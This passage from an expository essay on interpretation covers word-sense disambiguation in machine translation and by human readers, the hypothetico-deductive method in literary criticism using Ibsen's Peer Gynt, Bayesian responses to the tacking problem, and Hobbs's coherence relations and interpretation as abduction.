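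When Wu and colleagues weakened the announcement from "means" to "may mean", these figures fell to 39% and 75%. The models relied more on the sentence when the announcement was tentative, which is sensible because context should outweigh weaker evidence more easily. Less sensibly, they still adopted the new meaning about 60% of the time when told to use their own knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule.

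### Weaver's window

The idea of choosing a word's sense from the words around it is as old as machine translation. In his memorandum *Translation*, Warren Weaver (1949) imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who saw only the word "fast" could not tell whether it meant "rapid" or "motionless", but could decide if the hole also showed enough words on either side. Weaver thought that some number of words had to be enough, because someone who has read the whole book can tell what its middle word means, provided that the author wrote well enough to communicate at all.

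He wanted to know how small N could be. He supposed that it might be zero for an article known to be about a particular mathematical subject, where almost every word has only one meaning, and that it would have to be larger for sociology. He also wondered whether it would be better to look only at the nearest nouns. He found the number of possible phrases of the required length "horrifying", too large for a computer to store, so he called for statistical studies of how meaning depends on nearby words. He expected the resulting translations to contain errors, but at a known rate.

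In the English version of the *Schloss* story, the five words on either side of the ambiguous word include "key" but not "windows", so a program that used only those words would choose "lock". Ten words on either side would also include "windows", and the program should then choose "castle". Using more context can therefore reverse a choice as well as make it more secure.

The nearest words can also be the most misleading. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) includes the newspaper headline "Drunk Gets 9 Years in Violin Case". The adjacent word "violin" suggests that "case" means a container, but "Gets 9 Years" refers to a prison sentence, so "case" more likely means a legal case.

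### Bar-Hillel's objection

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that no amount of surrounding text would let a machine resolve every ambiguous word. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader chooses the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

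The reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, though the author hasn't mentioned their sizes. Bar-Hillel accused Weaver of a fallacy, because a whole book may settle the meaning of its middle word for the intelligent people it was written for, but it doesn't follow that the book settles it for a machine that has only the words. He also gave two sentences that no list of associated words could tell apart: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." Both contain exactly the same words, but the pen is for writing in the first and for children in the second.

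Bar-Hillel wrote that somebody who says such a thing in ordinary circumstances "almost certainly" means a playpen, but he admitted that the passage could come from a fairy tale or a dream, so he did not think that readers deduce the right meaning. In terms of likelihoods, his point is that readers can't get them from the story alone. The same is true of the *Schloss*. The window sentence favours "castle" so heavily because locks don't have windows, a fact no novelist would bother to state.

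His colleagues replied that one could give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, and called this "utterly chimerical". Part of his reason was that people know infinitely many facts. Somebody who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody at that time had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

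He was equally wary of glossaries for particular subjects, which give a word the meaning it usually has in, say, chemistry. Such a glossary in effect assigns the usual meaning a very high prior. It is very reliable, but when a chemist uses the word in another sense, the program produces a sentence that makes sense and is wrong, and the person correcting the translation has no reason to suspect it.

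Translation programs had trouble with distant evidence for decades. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) still recommended putting the clue far from the ambiguous word to make a program fail. Bar-Hillel was right that choosing a meaning takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that no program could have it. He thought people would have to write the encyclopaedia for the machine, whereas language models acquire much of this knowledge by training on enormous quantities of text. In that respect, the statistics of language have proved more useful than Bar-Hillel expected, as Weaver hoped, although it took far more text than the few words on either side of "fast".

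### How well translation systems now choose

Ambiguous words have become one of the easier parts of translation between major languages. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading systems on 13 kinds of difficulty, using sentences like those university teachers set for trainee translators. The systems did best on lexical ambiguity, averaging 97.0%, and eight of them had perfect scores. They did worst on multi-word expressions, such as idioms, where the average was 80.4%.

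The gap between systems is wider for smaller languages. *A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT* (Rehlinger, 2026) includes 50 items with ambiguous words. GPT-5 got 96% of them right, while the much smaller model Gemma 3 got 72%. Extra training on Luxembourgish texts raised Gemma's score to only 74%, one more correct item.

Rare senses caused more trouble for older systems. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *DIBIMT*, had 22 systems, the newest from 2024, translate 667 English sentences into eight languages. Each sentence contained an ambiguous word, often in an uncommon sense, and enough context to show which sense was right. The best system, GPT-4, chose correctly in 71% of the translations that the researchers could classify, though they could not classify about a quarter of its output. Newer systems would presumably do better. When a system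 chose a wrong sense, that sense was more common than the right one about three times out of four. For instance, Google Translate translated "delivered" in "The pitcher delivered the ball" with a Dutch verb for delivering goods. The systems behaved as if they gave too much weight to how common a sense is and too little to the context, like a translator who writes "castle" because castles are common in stories, despite the mention of a key.

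We can learn little from these scores about how models use clues in later sentences, because Manakhimova and colleagues deliberately chose items that need no wider context. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models could fit one sentence to another, and the best scored about 90%. But the clue always came first, and the vocabulary items tested whether a model would repeat a French word it had already used, which didn't require working out a word's sense.

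A closer parallel to the *Schloss* example comes from a test without translation. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models choose the right dictionary sense of a word from a list, and the best model scored 95.6%. One item was "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", where "study" could mean either an investigation or the document describing it. The next sentence mentions speculation about what "the report" would disclose. Three professional lexicographers and three leading models all took "study" to mean the document, although an earlier annotator had labelled it an investigation.

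Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. When the three lexicographers reviewed the 363 most doubtful items, all three chose different senses for 29 of them. The author may not have had such a fine distinction in mind, in which case there is no single intended sense to infer from later text.

### Readers who get the clue late

Psychologists can see what late context does to human readers by recording where their eyes rest and for how long. Susan Duffy, Robin Morris and Keith Rayner (1988), in *Lexical Ambiguity and Fixation Times in Reading*, had people read sentences that each contained an ambiguous noun. Some nouns, like "pitcher", had two meanings that were about equally common. Others, like "port", had one much more common meaning, and the rest of the sentence always supported the rarer one. The clue to the noun's meaning came either before or after it. For example, some readers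 read that the port had been a great success before learning that a hostess had served it to her guests. For comparison, other readers saw an unambiguous word, such as "soup", in the same place.

When the clue came late, readers looked at words like "pitcher" for longer than at unambiguous words, as if the two meanings were competing. They spent no extra time on words like "port", but slowed down when they reached the part of the sentence that showed it was a drink. When the clue came early, they spent no extra time on "pitcher" but did on "port", even though they already had good reason to expect a drink. The researchers concluded that both meanings of a word become available, the more common one sooner, and that earlier context can speed up the rarer meaning without blocking the common one.

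So people are sensitive to both the prior and the context, but they don't seem to keep the less likely meaning available, whereas the calculation does. After the key sentence, "castle" still has a probability of 0.13, which later evidence can raise again without extra work. A reader who has settled on the harbour has to go back and reinterpret the sentence.

In *Taking on Semantic Commitments*, Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner (1990) proposed that readers commit quickly to one of two unrelated meanings of a word but can leave closely related senses undecided until they need to choose. They compared words that have unrelated meanings with words like "newspaper", which can refer to a printed copy or to the company that publishes it. A late clue to the less expected meaning slowed readers down when the meanings were unrelated, but the clue's timing made little difference with words like "newspaper".

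"Study", which could mean an investigation or a document, is probably a word of this second sort, and a reader could reach "the report" without having decided which was meant. The two meanings of *Schloss*, "lock" and "castle", both go back to the German verb for closing, but they are now so far apart that a German reader would probably have to choose. He may well picture a lock when he reads about the key, then be briefly confused when the text mentions windows. The translator, unlike him, can read the whole page before choosing a word.

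## What deductive confirmation demands and where it fails

The translator chose a sense for *Schloss* by asking how probable the author's next two remarks were on each reading, although neither sense entailed either remark. *Deductive confirmation* is a stricter account of evidence. It holds that evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis entails the evidence, usually with the help of further premises. Philosophers developed this account mainly with the natural sciences in mind, but some have argued that it also describes how scholars justify their readings of plays and poems.

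### The hypothetico-deductive method

The procedure behind this account is the *hypothetico-deductive method*. An investigator proposes a hypothesis that she can't check directly, deduces something from it that she can check, and then checks it. *Interpretation and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method* (Folde 2016) gives the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. This alone doesn't imply anything about the colour of a particular bird, but it does once we add that the bird is a raven. A premise that a hypothesis needs before it entails anything we can check is called an *auxiliary assumption*.

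If the bird is white, the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption can't both be true. The investigator can't decide by logic alone which to give up, since she may have been looking at a dove. If the bird is black, she still hasn't proved that all ravens are black. Ring points out in *Ist hypothetisch-deduktive Methodik für geisteswissenschaftliches Interpretieren anwendbar?* that inferring a hypothesis from the truth of its consequences is a fallacy. A successful test therefore only supports the hypothesis, which remains open to further tests.

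### One method for physics and poetry

Many nineteenth-century writers on *hermeneutics*, the theory of interpretation, thought that the humanities needed their own method. Wilhelm Dilthey held that natural scientists explain events, whereas students of human life have to understand what people's actions and works mean. John Stuart Mill thought that one method would do for both. In *Hermeneutics and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal took Mill's side. According to Lagger, in *Operiert die Hermeneutik des 19. Jahrhunderts tatsächlich hypothetisch-deduktiv?*, Føllesdal thought that the methods had never differed, and that interpreters applied the hypothetico-deductive method to texts, works of art, actions and other meaningful things. He thought that they were using it even when they moved back and forth between the parts of a text and the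 whole, in the hermeneutic circle.

The German scholar Heide Göttner had independently defended a similar view in *Logik der Interpretation* (1973). Her example was a love song by the medieval poet Walther von der Vogelweide, which begins with a man offering a garland to a girl he addresses as "lady".

According to Folde, they hoped that if critics tested their readings as physicists test their theories, interpretation would be as exact and reliable as physics and would no longer seem a mysterious gift. All the empirical sciences would also share one method and the same general goals. The American critic E. D. Hirsch likewise held that the hypothetico-deductive process was fundamental to both the sciences and the humanities. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* accuses him of uncritically equating genuine knowledge with scientific knowledge. Even if he did, his claim about method could still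 be right, and we can test it by trying the method on a text.

Mantzavinos, in *Hermeneutics*, sets out the method in five steps:

1. Propose some readings of the text. They may refer to things nobody can observe, such as the author's intentions.
2. Deduce consequences from them, with the help of other premises, that are easier to check.
3. Gather evidence about these consequences. It may include the author's comments on the work, his other writings, biographical facts, rhyme, rhythm and the frequency of particular words.
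4. Check the readings against the evidence and compare them with one another.
5. Evaluate one reading by several values, such as truth and beauty, or several readings by one value.

Mantzavinos denies that any mechanical procedure can make the final choice, in science or in interpretation. Interpreters have to use their fallible judgment and let others criticise it.

### The stranger in *Peer Gynt*

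Føllesdal's example was a character in the last act of Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*, whom he calls the stranger. Peer is sailing home to Norway in rough weather when a fellow passenger appears beside him, talks to him briefly and disappears. After the ship sinks, Peer is clinging to an upturned boat when the passenger reappears in the water and starts another baffling conversation. Critics have taken the stranger to be anxiety, death, the devil, Lord Byron or Ibsen himself.

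Martin Svenden argued in 1922 that the stranger was Ibsen. Most of his evidence, which Ring sets out in full, consists of resemblances between the two:

| The stranger | Ibsen |
|---|---|
| is as white as a sheet | had a complexion like plaster |
| stays indoors during the day | stayed indoors when he was writing the play |
| enjoys the storm and the shipwreck | had a taste for anything that broke the rules |
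| has a scientific interest in anatomy and asks to dissect Peer's body | occasionally used words like "anatomy" |
| would like to be Peer's moral guide | wanted to rouse the Norwegian people |
| assures Peer that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act | wrote the play |

Svenden didn't present this as a deduction, but Ring shows how to turn it into one. The argument from the white face becomes:

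- If a character represents a real person, whatever is typical of the character is typical of that person.
- The stranger represents Ibsen.
- A white face is typical of the stranger.
- Therefore a white face is typical of Ibsen.

The reading is the claim that the stranger represents Ibsen, and the other premises are auxiliary assumptions. The argument is valid and Ibsen was pale, so his complexion supports the reading.

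Føllesdal still thought Svenden's case was weak. He advised critics to look for specific resemblances rather than many of them, to consider facts they hadn't cited, and to examine their auxiliary assumptions. Svenden does badly on all three. Ring objects, for example, that using the word "anatomy" is not the same as having a scientific interest in it. The remark about the fifth act supports the reading only if nobody except an author can know what will happen to his characters. Føllesdal gave counterexamples to that assumption, such as the witches in *Macbeth*, who know much of Macbeth's future but are not taken to be the author.

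Føllesdal rejected the reading but still regarded Svenden's argument as an example of the method. Ring is less sure, because Svenden never states several of the premises and may never have thought of them. If an argument counts as hypothetico-deductive whenever a philosopher can supply enough premises, we learn very little about critics by calling their arguments hypothetico-deductive.

### Why the words rarely follow from the reading

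The argument from the white face uses the stranger's appearance in the play as one of its premises and deduces a fact about Ibsen rather than anything he wrote. But critics also want to know whether a reading accounts for the text, and for that they need to deduce the words from the reading.

We could deduce that the stranger is pale from Ibsen's pallor and Svenden's reading if we assumed that an author who puts himself into a play gives the character all his own typical features. But this assumption is false, because authors who portray themselves leave out some of their features and disguise others. Ibsen wrote plays for a living and the stranger never mentions having written one, which would be enough to refute the reading if the assumption were true.

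Ring's general premise is too strong for the same reason. Asking to dissect people seems typical of the stranger, so the premise would commit Svenden to saying that Ibsen made such requests too. If Svenden replies that this isn't typical of the stranger, he needs a way to tell which features are typical other than by finding out which ones Ibsen shared.

The premise that would let us deduce the text is false. A more cautious premise is that a character who represents somebody shares *some* of that person's features. This is probably true, but it doesn't entail that the stranger is pale, since he might resemble Ibsen in other ways.

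Ordinary remarks raise the same difficulty. Suppose Sita meant the car's boot when she said there was something in the boot. To deduce her words from this reading, her host would have to assume that anyone who wanted to tell him about something in the car would use exactly those words. But she could have said "We've left a bag in the car", or pointed, or decided not to bother him. Similarly, a critic might think the girl in Walther's song is a noblewoman and deduce the word "lady" from the premise that suitors always use the correct title. But a suitor holding a garland may well call a farmer's daughter "lady" because he hopes she will like it.

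Mantzavinos (2019), in *Hermeneutik als rationale Methodenlehre der Interpretation*, requires interpreters to rely only on general laws that have passed tests in other contexts. This sensibly guards against premises that a critic has invented to save a reading. But Mantzavinos's example of such a law is that every written document has a human author, and a law this safe implies almost nothing about which words an author will choose.

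The natural response is to assume only that authors who portray themselves *usually* keep their own complexion. But then it follows at most that the stranger is probably pale, and he could have red cheeks without making any of the premises false. A missing feature therefore no longer refutes the reading, and we can no longer deduce that the feature is present.

Ring allows critics to derive consequences by statistical rules as well as deductive ones. This makes the method much more usable but changes how the evidence supports a reading. If the reading only makes a white face probable, the critic has to ask how probable a white face would have been if the reading were wrong. For instance, if Ibsen made all his sinister characters pale, the stranger's white face would be weak evidence of whom he represents.

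Some interpretive arguments run the other way and deduce the reading from the evidence. Bisschop (2021), in *The Epistemology of Textual Interpretation*, gives the example of a verse in Luke's Gospel in which Jesus tells his disciples to sell their cloaks and buy swords. Soon afterwards he stops one of them from fighting. A critic might argue that we should take any saying metaphorically if it is radically at odds with everything else Jesus said, that this one is, and that we should therefore take it metaphorically. The argument is valid, but people sometimes contradict themselves or change their minds, so the critic has to defend the general premise for this speaker. Bisschop also points out that using a deductive argument doesn't commit anyone to the hypothetico-deductive method.

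### The tacking problem

Deductive confirmation is too permissive as well as too strict. Suppose that H is a reading, A is the set of auxiliary assumptions, and H and A together entail some evidence, E. Let X be any other claim that is consistent with them. Then:

1. Because H and A entail E, E is true in every possible situation in which H and A are both true.
2. In every situation in which H, X and A are all true, H and A are both true.
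3. So E is true in every situation in which H, X and A are all true, which means that they entail E.

Suppose evidence E confirms any hypothesis that entails it with the help of the auxiliary assumptions. If E confirms a hypothesis H in this way, it also confirms "H and X", where X can be an irrelevant claim, because deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. Philosophers call this the *tacking problem*, since X is simply tacked on to H.

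Suppose a critic adds to Svenden's reading that the ship's cook represents Napoleon. Together with Ring's premises, the enlarged reading still entails that Ibsen was pale. So Ibsen's complexion confirms the claim that the stranger represents Ibsen and the cook Napoleon. The critic could also identify the captain with Julius Caesar, and the same evidence would confirm that reading too.

The claim about Napoleon, taken alone, entails nothing about Ibsen's face, so it doesn't immediately follow that Ibsen's complexion confirms it. But it is natural to think that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever the hypothesis entails. Since "H and X" entails X, this principle would make Ibsen's pale face evidence that the cook represents Napoleon, and almost anything would be evidence for almost anything else. Defenders of deductive confirmation therefore have to reject the principle and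 accept that evidence can confirm a reading while giving no support to part of it, though the method gives them no way to identify that part.

Critics do propose readings with several parts. Ring notes that the critic who identified the stranger with Lord Byron actually concluded that he was both Byron and the devil. If all the evidence had concerned the devil, we would want to object that the critic had given no reason to bring in Byron, but the evidence would still confirm the whole reading in the method's sense.

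According to Mantzavinos, the philosopher Oliver Scholz calls this difficulty "the relevance problem" and, because of it, doubts that the method is fruitful. The claim about Napoleon has nothing to do with the evidence, but it doesn't contradict the evidence or make the deduction invalid. A conclusion can follow from a set of premises even if some of them contribute nothing, so entailment alone can't distinguish the relevant parts of a reading from the irrelevant ones.

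### Rival readings and Folde's dilemma

Deductive confirmation also gives us no way to rank different readings that entail the same text. People often imagine death as pale, and frightened people turn white. With suitable auxiliary assumptions, we could deduce the stranger's white face from the reading that he is death, or anxiety, as easily as from the reading that he is Ibsen. His face would then confirm all three readings.

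As Lagger reports, Føllesdal accepted that one can always deduce the same consequences from some other set of hypotheses. Philosophers of science often recommend choosing the simplest, but Føllesdal didn't try to settle what makes one hypothesis simpler than another or why a simple one deserves more trust.

This matters more for critics than for physicists, who can often devise a new experiment to decide between two theories. Critics usually have only the text. New evidence sometimes turns up, as with the Rosetta Stone, which Bisschop mentions, but nobody can arrange such a discovery to settle a dispute. Føllesdal therefore told critics to compare how simple, complete and specific their readings were. This is good advice, but it goes beyond deduction. Specific evidence is valuable because we wouldn't expect to find it if a rival reading were right, and a critic can't learn that by deducing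 the evidence from her own reading.

Føllesdal also accepted that several readings might be equally plausible, perhaps because Ibsen wanted to leave the stranger's identity open. Ibsen might even have included the stranger on a whim, and could then have given him almost any lines. That reading could be true, but no particular line follows from it, so no line could confirm it deductively.

Folde considers several objections of this kind and finds none fatal if defenders of the method modify their claim. The modified claim is that when scholars argue for an empirical hypothesis about a work, their justification can be reconstructed as using the hypothetico-deductive method, among others. This claim doesn't cover readings that no evidence could support or undermine, or critics who don't argue for their readings. It also allows that critics may use other methods and may never have thought of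 their arguments as deductions.

This leads to Folde's dilemma. The modified claim is defensible, but it covers only some of what literary scholars do, so it doesn't show that interpreting literature is in general a scientific activity. The original claim would show this if it were true, but it is false. Someone could insist that only the interpretations covered by the modified claim are scientific, but Folde knows of nobody who defends this, and it is certainly not what Føllesdal or Göttner had in mind.

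The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single method for all the sciences. It matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether Svenden's evidence is good, because she can accept that the method works for only some readings. But she will want to know what the other methods are, and the modified claim doesn't identify them.

### Excluding irrelevant claims

One way to deal with the tacking problem is to keep the deduction but restrict what counts as confirmation. Ken Gemes defended this approach in *Hypothetico-Deductivism: Incomplete but not Hopeless* (2005), and Jan Sprenger surveyed the main proposals in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (2011). The basic idea is to divide a hypothesis into parts and let the evidence confirm only the parts the deduction needs. We can remove the claim about Napoleon from the enlarged reading and still deduce that Ibsen was pale,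 so Ibsen's complexion does not confirm the claim about Napoleon.

Consequences need a similar restriction. If a reading entails that Ibsen was pale, it also entails that Ibsen was pale or whales are mammals. This second consequence is true because whales are mammals, so a critic could confirm her reading by checking a fact about zoology. To prevent this, we can ignore consequences that contain an idle clause. The clause about whales is idle because we could replace it with any other clause and the reading would still entail the result.

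These restrictions exclude the obvious cases, but the result depends on how we divide the hypothesis. The claim that the stranger represents Ibsen and the cook represents Napoleon is logically equivalent to this pair of claims:

- The cook represents Napoleon.
- If the cook represents Napoleon, the stranger represents Ibsen.

If we divide it this way, we need both claims to deduce anything about Ibsen's complexion, so the evidence confirms the claim about Napoleon after all. The division is artificial, but we can't rule it out by looking only at what the claims entail, because both versions entail the same things. We need a separate account of which divisions are natural. Even with one, the restrictions wouldn't allow a text to confirm the many true readings that don't entail it.

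Mantzavinos relies instead on critical discussion among interpreters, which he thinks the last of his five steps makes possible. Other critics would certainly object to Napoleon. But they would need a reason, presumably that nothing in the play suggests him, and under the deductive test this doesn't count against the enlarged reading. Discussion may reveal the fault without explaining why it is a fault. Mantzavinos could reply that fallible judgment is all we have, here as elsewhere. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a recipe for choosing readings, but we might still expect an account of confirmation to explain what is wrong with such an obvious mistake.

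### Inference to the best explanation

Scholz proposed that interpreters should use *inference to the best explanation*, or abduction, in which they accept whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Bisschop suggests that there may also have to be enough evidence, and that the best hypothesis may have to be reasonably probable and clearly ahead of the next best.

This rule avoids both main faults in deductive confirmation. A hypothesis can explain something without entailing it. If Sita had just remembered a bag in the car, that explains why she mentioned the boot, even though she could have put it differently. Adding the claim about Napoleon complicates Svenden's reading without explaining anything more, so the reading without it is better.

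Petraschka (2016), in *Der Schluss auf die beste Erklärung im Kontext der Literaturinterpretation*, considers how to apply inference to the best explanation to literature. Philosophers of science judge explanations by their simplicity, unity, precision and range, and by whether they describe a mechanism. Petraschka finds that all of these criteria are relevant to literary interpretation, but that simplicity and mechanism cause trouble. Critics may prefer a complex interpretation because it gives them more aesthetic pleasure, and it is doubtful whether an author's intentions produce a text through a causal mechanism in any narrow sense.

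Nobody can measure how well a reading meets these criteria, but Petraschka points out that critics only have to compare one reading with another. For example, reading the stranger as Ibsen seems to have a greater range than reading him as anxiety, because it also helps explain his remark about the fifth act.

Mantzavinos objects that inference to the best explanation assumes both that we can state necessary and sufficient conditions for being an explanation and that everyone agrees about which explanation is best. He thinks both assumptions are untenable. Bisschop replies that the rule works even if we use the word "explanation" loosely, and he treats criteria such as simplicity as rules of thumb that people may challenge. Bisschop seems right, since somebody who comes home to find milk on the kitchen floor and a cat licking its paws can settle on an explanation without defining the word.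 Mantzavinos also expects interpreters to distinguish good readings from bad ones without a formula or any guarantee of agreement, so he can hardly object that the rival method leaves them to do the same.

It is harder to explain why a reading that meets the criteria should be more likely to be true. Bisschop's sample of criteria includes beauty, on the principle that a hypothesis is more probable if it gives informed people more aesthetic pleasure. Bisschop admits that such principles are controversial, and this one looks wrong for readings. An ingenious critic may find a beautiful reading of a clumsy poem, but that is hardly evidence that the poet meant it. Mantzavinos avoids the mistake by treating beauty and truth as separate aims.

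The best available explanation may also be a poor one. If critics had considered only the Byron and devil readings, one would have been the better explanation, but both might still have been wrong. Bisschop's requirement that a reading reach a minimum probability deals with such cases, but to apply it we need a way to judge how probable a reading is.

### How much an irrelevant claim can gain

Bayesians, who measure support by changes in probability, accept that evidence for H can also be evidence for "H and X". They reply that it usually increases the probability of "H and X" by very little, and we can calculate how much. To keep the formulas short, we can treat the auxiliary assumptions as already known. If H entails E, then E is certain given H, so P(E | H) = 1 and Bayes' rule becomes:

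P(H | E) = P(H) ÷ P(E)

"H and X" also entails E, so the same is true of it:

P(H and X | E) = P(H and X) ÷ P(E)

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So P(H and X) = P(X | H) × P(H), and we can substitute this into the last formula:

P(H and X | E) = P(X | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = P(X | H) × P(H | E)

To find how much the conjunction has gained, we subtract its original probability, P(X | H) × P(H):

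P(H and X | E) − P(H and X) = P(X | H) × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

The expression in square brackets is the amount that H gains. The conjunction gains only this amount multiplied by the probability of X given H.

Suppose that Svenden's reading has an initial probability of 0.1 and entails evidence whose initial probability is 0.2. The evidence raises the probability of the reading to 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Suppose also that, if the reading is right, the probability that the cook represents Napoleon is 0.001. The probability of an enlarged reading that includes this claim then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, a gain of only 0.0004. If the evidence has no bearing on whom the cook represents, the probability that he represents Napoleon doesn't change.

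One objection is that this depends on how we measure support. The evidence made both readings five times as probable, so it supports them equally if we measure support by that ratio. But the enlarged reading is still a thousand times less probable than Svenden's, whichever measure we use, so a critic deciding what to believe has no reason to include Napoleon. The evidence does support the enlarged reading, which may sound odd but seems harmless, since half of that reading has become more probable.

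The result doesn't require the reading to entail the evidence. Suppose that H only makes E more probable, and that adding X makes no further difference, so that P(E | H and X) = P(E | H). Then:

P(H and X | E) = P(E | H) × P(X | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = P(X | H) × P(H | E)

This is the same as before, so the conjunction gains only P(X | H) times as much as H. The Bayesian answer therefore also applies to readings that don't entail the author's words, which is nearly all of them.

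When X does make the evidence more probable, the conjunction gains more than this fraction. Suppose that the stranger in the North Sea had boasted of once swimming the Hellespont, as Byron did. The boast would be much more probable if Ibsen had both Byron and the devil in mind than if he had only the devil. It would give the critic a good reason to bring in Byron, though it could never make the double reading more probable than the claim that the stranger is the devil, because the double reading includes that claim.

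Probability doesn't help us choose between two readings that both entail the evidence, because we divide the prior probability of each by the same number, P(E), and the odds between them stay the same. If the stranger's white face follows both from his being death and from his being Ibsen, a critic who thought death was the more likely reading beforehand should still think so afterwards. To change her mind, she would need evidence that is more probable on one reading than on the other. The remark about the fifth act might be such evidence. Death would presumably also know that Peer's time had not yet come, but Ibsen had more reason to make the stranger talk about acts if he was portraying himself.

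## Coherence as connection between the things explained

Petraschka's criteria for a good explanation included unity, and readers similarly expect the sentences of a text to be related. Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, gave an example in which they don't seem to be: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Both sentences could be true of the same man, but a reader will wonder why the author mentioned the spinach, and may try to supply a reason. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, suggest a spinach shortage in France as a possible reason.

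*Coherence* is the degree to which a reading connects the things it explains with one another. The sentences about John are consistent but unconnected, so coherence must be more than consistency. It also differs from simplicity, because the simplest reading is just that John took a train and likes spinach, and any reading that connects these facts has to add something to the text. If we suppose that John was on his way to a spinach festival, the passage becomes more coherent but our account of it becomes less simple.

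Coherence in this sense requires more than a shared subject. Jurafsky and Martin point out that texts also hold together because writers keep returning to the same people and things and use related words, such as "chimney", "garret" and "window" in a description of a house. But both of Hobbs's sentences are about John, and they still puzzle the reader. If the second had been "Trains from Paris to Lyon carry bicycles", it would have mentioned trains and Paris, as the first does, and the reader would have been just as puzzled. "He had to attend a conference" mentions neither trains nor Paris, but it gives John a reason to travel.

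Coherence is evidence of what an author meant because authors usually try to write coherently. In *Why Is Discourse Coherent?*, Hobbs (1978) traced coherence to the requirements of successful communication. One of these, similar to Grice's maxims, is that speakers relate their message to the goals of the conversation.

### Coherence relations

Hobbs calls the links between neighbouring sentences *coherence relations*. In *Clause-internal coherence*, he argues that they are mostly the relations we commonly find between events in the world, such as cause and similarity. The table shows the main ones, with different ways to continue after "John took a train to Istanbul."

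| Relation | How the sentences connect | Possible next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One describes the cause of what the other describes | He had to attend a conference. |
| Occasion | One sets up the situation in which the other begins | He spent a week looking at mosques. |
| Violated expectation | One would normally lead us to expect the opposite of the other | But he is terrified of trains. |
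| Parallel | They describe similar things in the same way | His wife took a train to Vienna. |
| Contrast | One denies of something similar what the other asserts | His wife flew. |
| Elaboration | They describe the same situation | He crossed Europe by rail. |

Hobbs also includes a relation in which one sentence provides the background for another. In *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, the most widely used scheme for classifying these relations, a further detail about the same thing is an elaboration, so the date of the Louvre's construction could elaborate the statement that it is France's biggest tourist site. Hobbs doesn't count this as elaboration, because being popular and being old are different situations. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest collection of texts annotated under Rhetorical Structure Theory uses 78 relations in 16 classes.

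Authors often leave the relation for readers to work out. The annotators of another collection, the Penn Discourse TreeBank, marked about 18,000 relations that authors had signalled with a word such as "because", and about 16,000 that they had not. For each unsignalled relation, the annotators first chose a word the author could have used. In John's case, "because" would make his taste for spinach the reason for his journey and "but" would make it an obstacle, and neither makes much sense without a further story.

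Readers also look for these connections within a single clause. If we read that a car hit a jogger last night, we assume that the victim was jogging at the time, though we wouldn't assume that a professor hit by a car was teaching. Hobbs once suggested to his jogging group, after rain, that they take "the muddy way", and everyone laughed. He meant only to identify the route, a short cut, but he seemed to be giving the mud as a reason for taking it.

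### Interpretation as abduction

Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1988), in *Interpretation as Abduction*, proposed a general method of interpretation that could find such connections, and Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) developed it in a longer article with the same title. They held that to interpret a text is to find the smallest explanation of why it would be true. Their method, *weighted abduction*, works roughly as follows:

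1. Translate the text into a set of logical statements, leaving any ambiguities unresolved.
2. Try to prove these statements from what the speaker and hearer both already know.
3. Assume whatever can't be proved, and pay a cost for each assumption.
4. If two statements could be about the same thing, treat them as one and pay only once.
5. Choose the proof with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a hearer is told, "The Boston office called." She knows that there is an office in Boston and that John works there. She can therefore prove everything in the sentence except that a call took place. She assumes that it did, and this is the new information the speaker wanted to give her. In constructing the proof, she also works out that the caller was a person rather than the office itself.

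This resembles the deductive standard, since the assumptions and the shared knowledge together entail the text. Svenden needed a false general premise to deduce the stranger's pallor from Ibsen's. Hobbs and colleagues avoid false premises by qualifying their general rules. They write that anything flies if it is a bird and certain other unlisted conditions hold, rather than that all birds fly. An interpreter can't prove that the conditions hold for a particular bird and can only assume it. Hobbs makes this assumption count more against an interpretation when the rule is less reliable.

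Svenden could likewise have said that authors who portray themselves keep their own complexion if certain other conditions hold. The added conditions keep the claim from being false, and the stranger's white face follows from it once Svenden assumes them. But a rival critic can deduce the white face from almost any other reading in the same way, so entailment no longer distinguishes good readings from bad ones, and the comparison depends entirely on the costs. The costs also deal with the tacking problem, at least in simple cases. The claim that the ship's cook represents Napoleon helps prove nothing in the text, so the lowest-cost proof leaves it out.

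Hobbs treats a coherence relation as one more thing to prove. In his example, the police prohibit some women from demonstrating, and the next sentence is "They feared violence." One way to connect the sentences is to show that the fear caused the prohibition. An interpreter can do this with some ordinary knowledge:

- People who fear something don't want it to happen.
- Demonstrations cause violence.
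- People who don't want an effect don't want its cause.
- People in authority prohibit what they don't want.
- The police are in authority.

The proof succeeds only if the people who feared violence are the people who issued the prohibition, so "they" must be the police. The interpreter didn't have to resolve the pronoun separately. If the text had read "because they advocated violence", the shortest proof would have used the fact that advocating something tends to bring it about, and "they" would have been the women.

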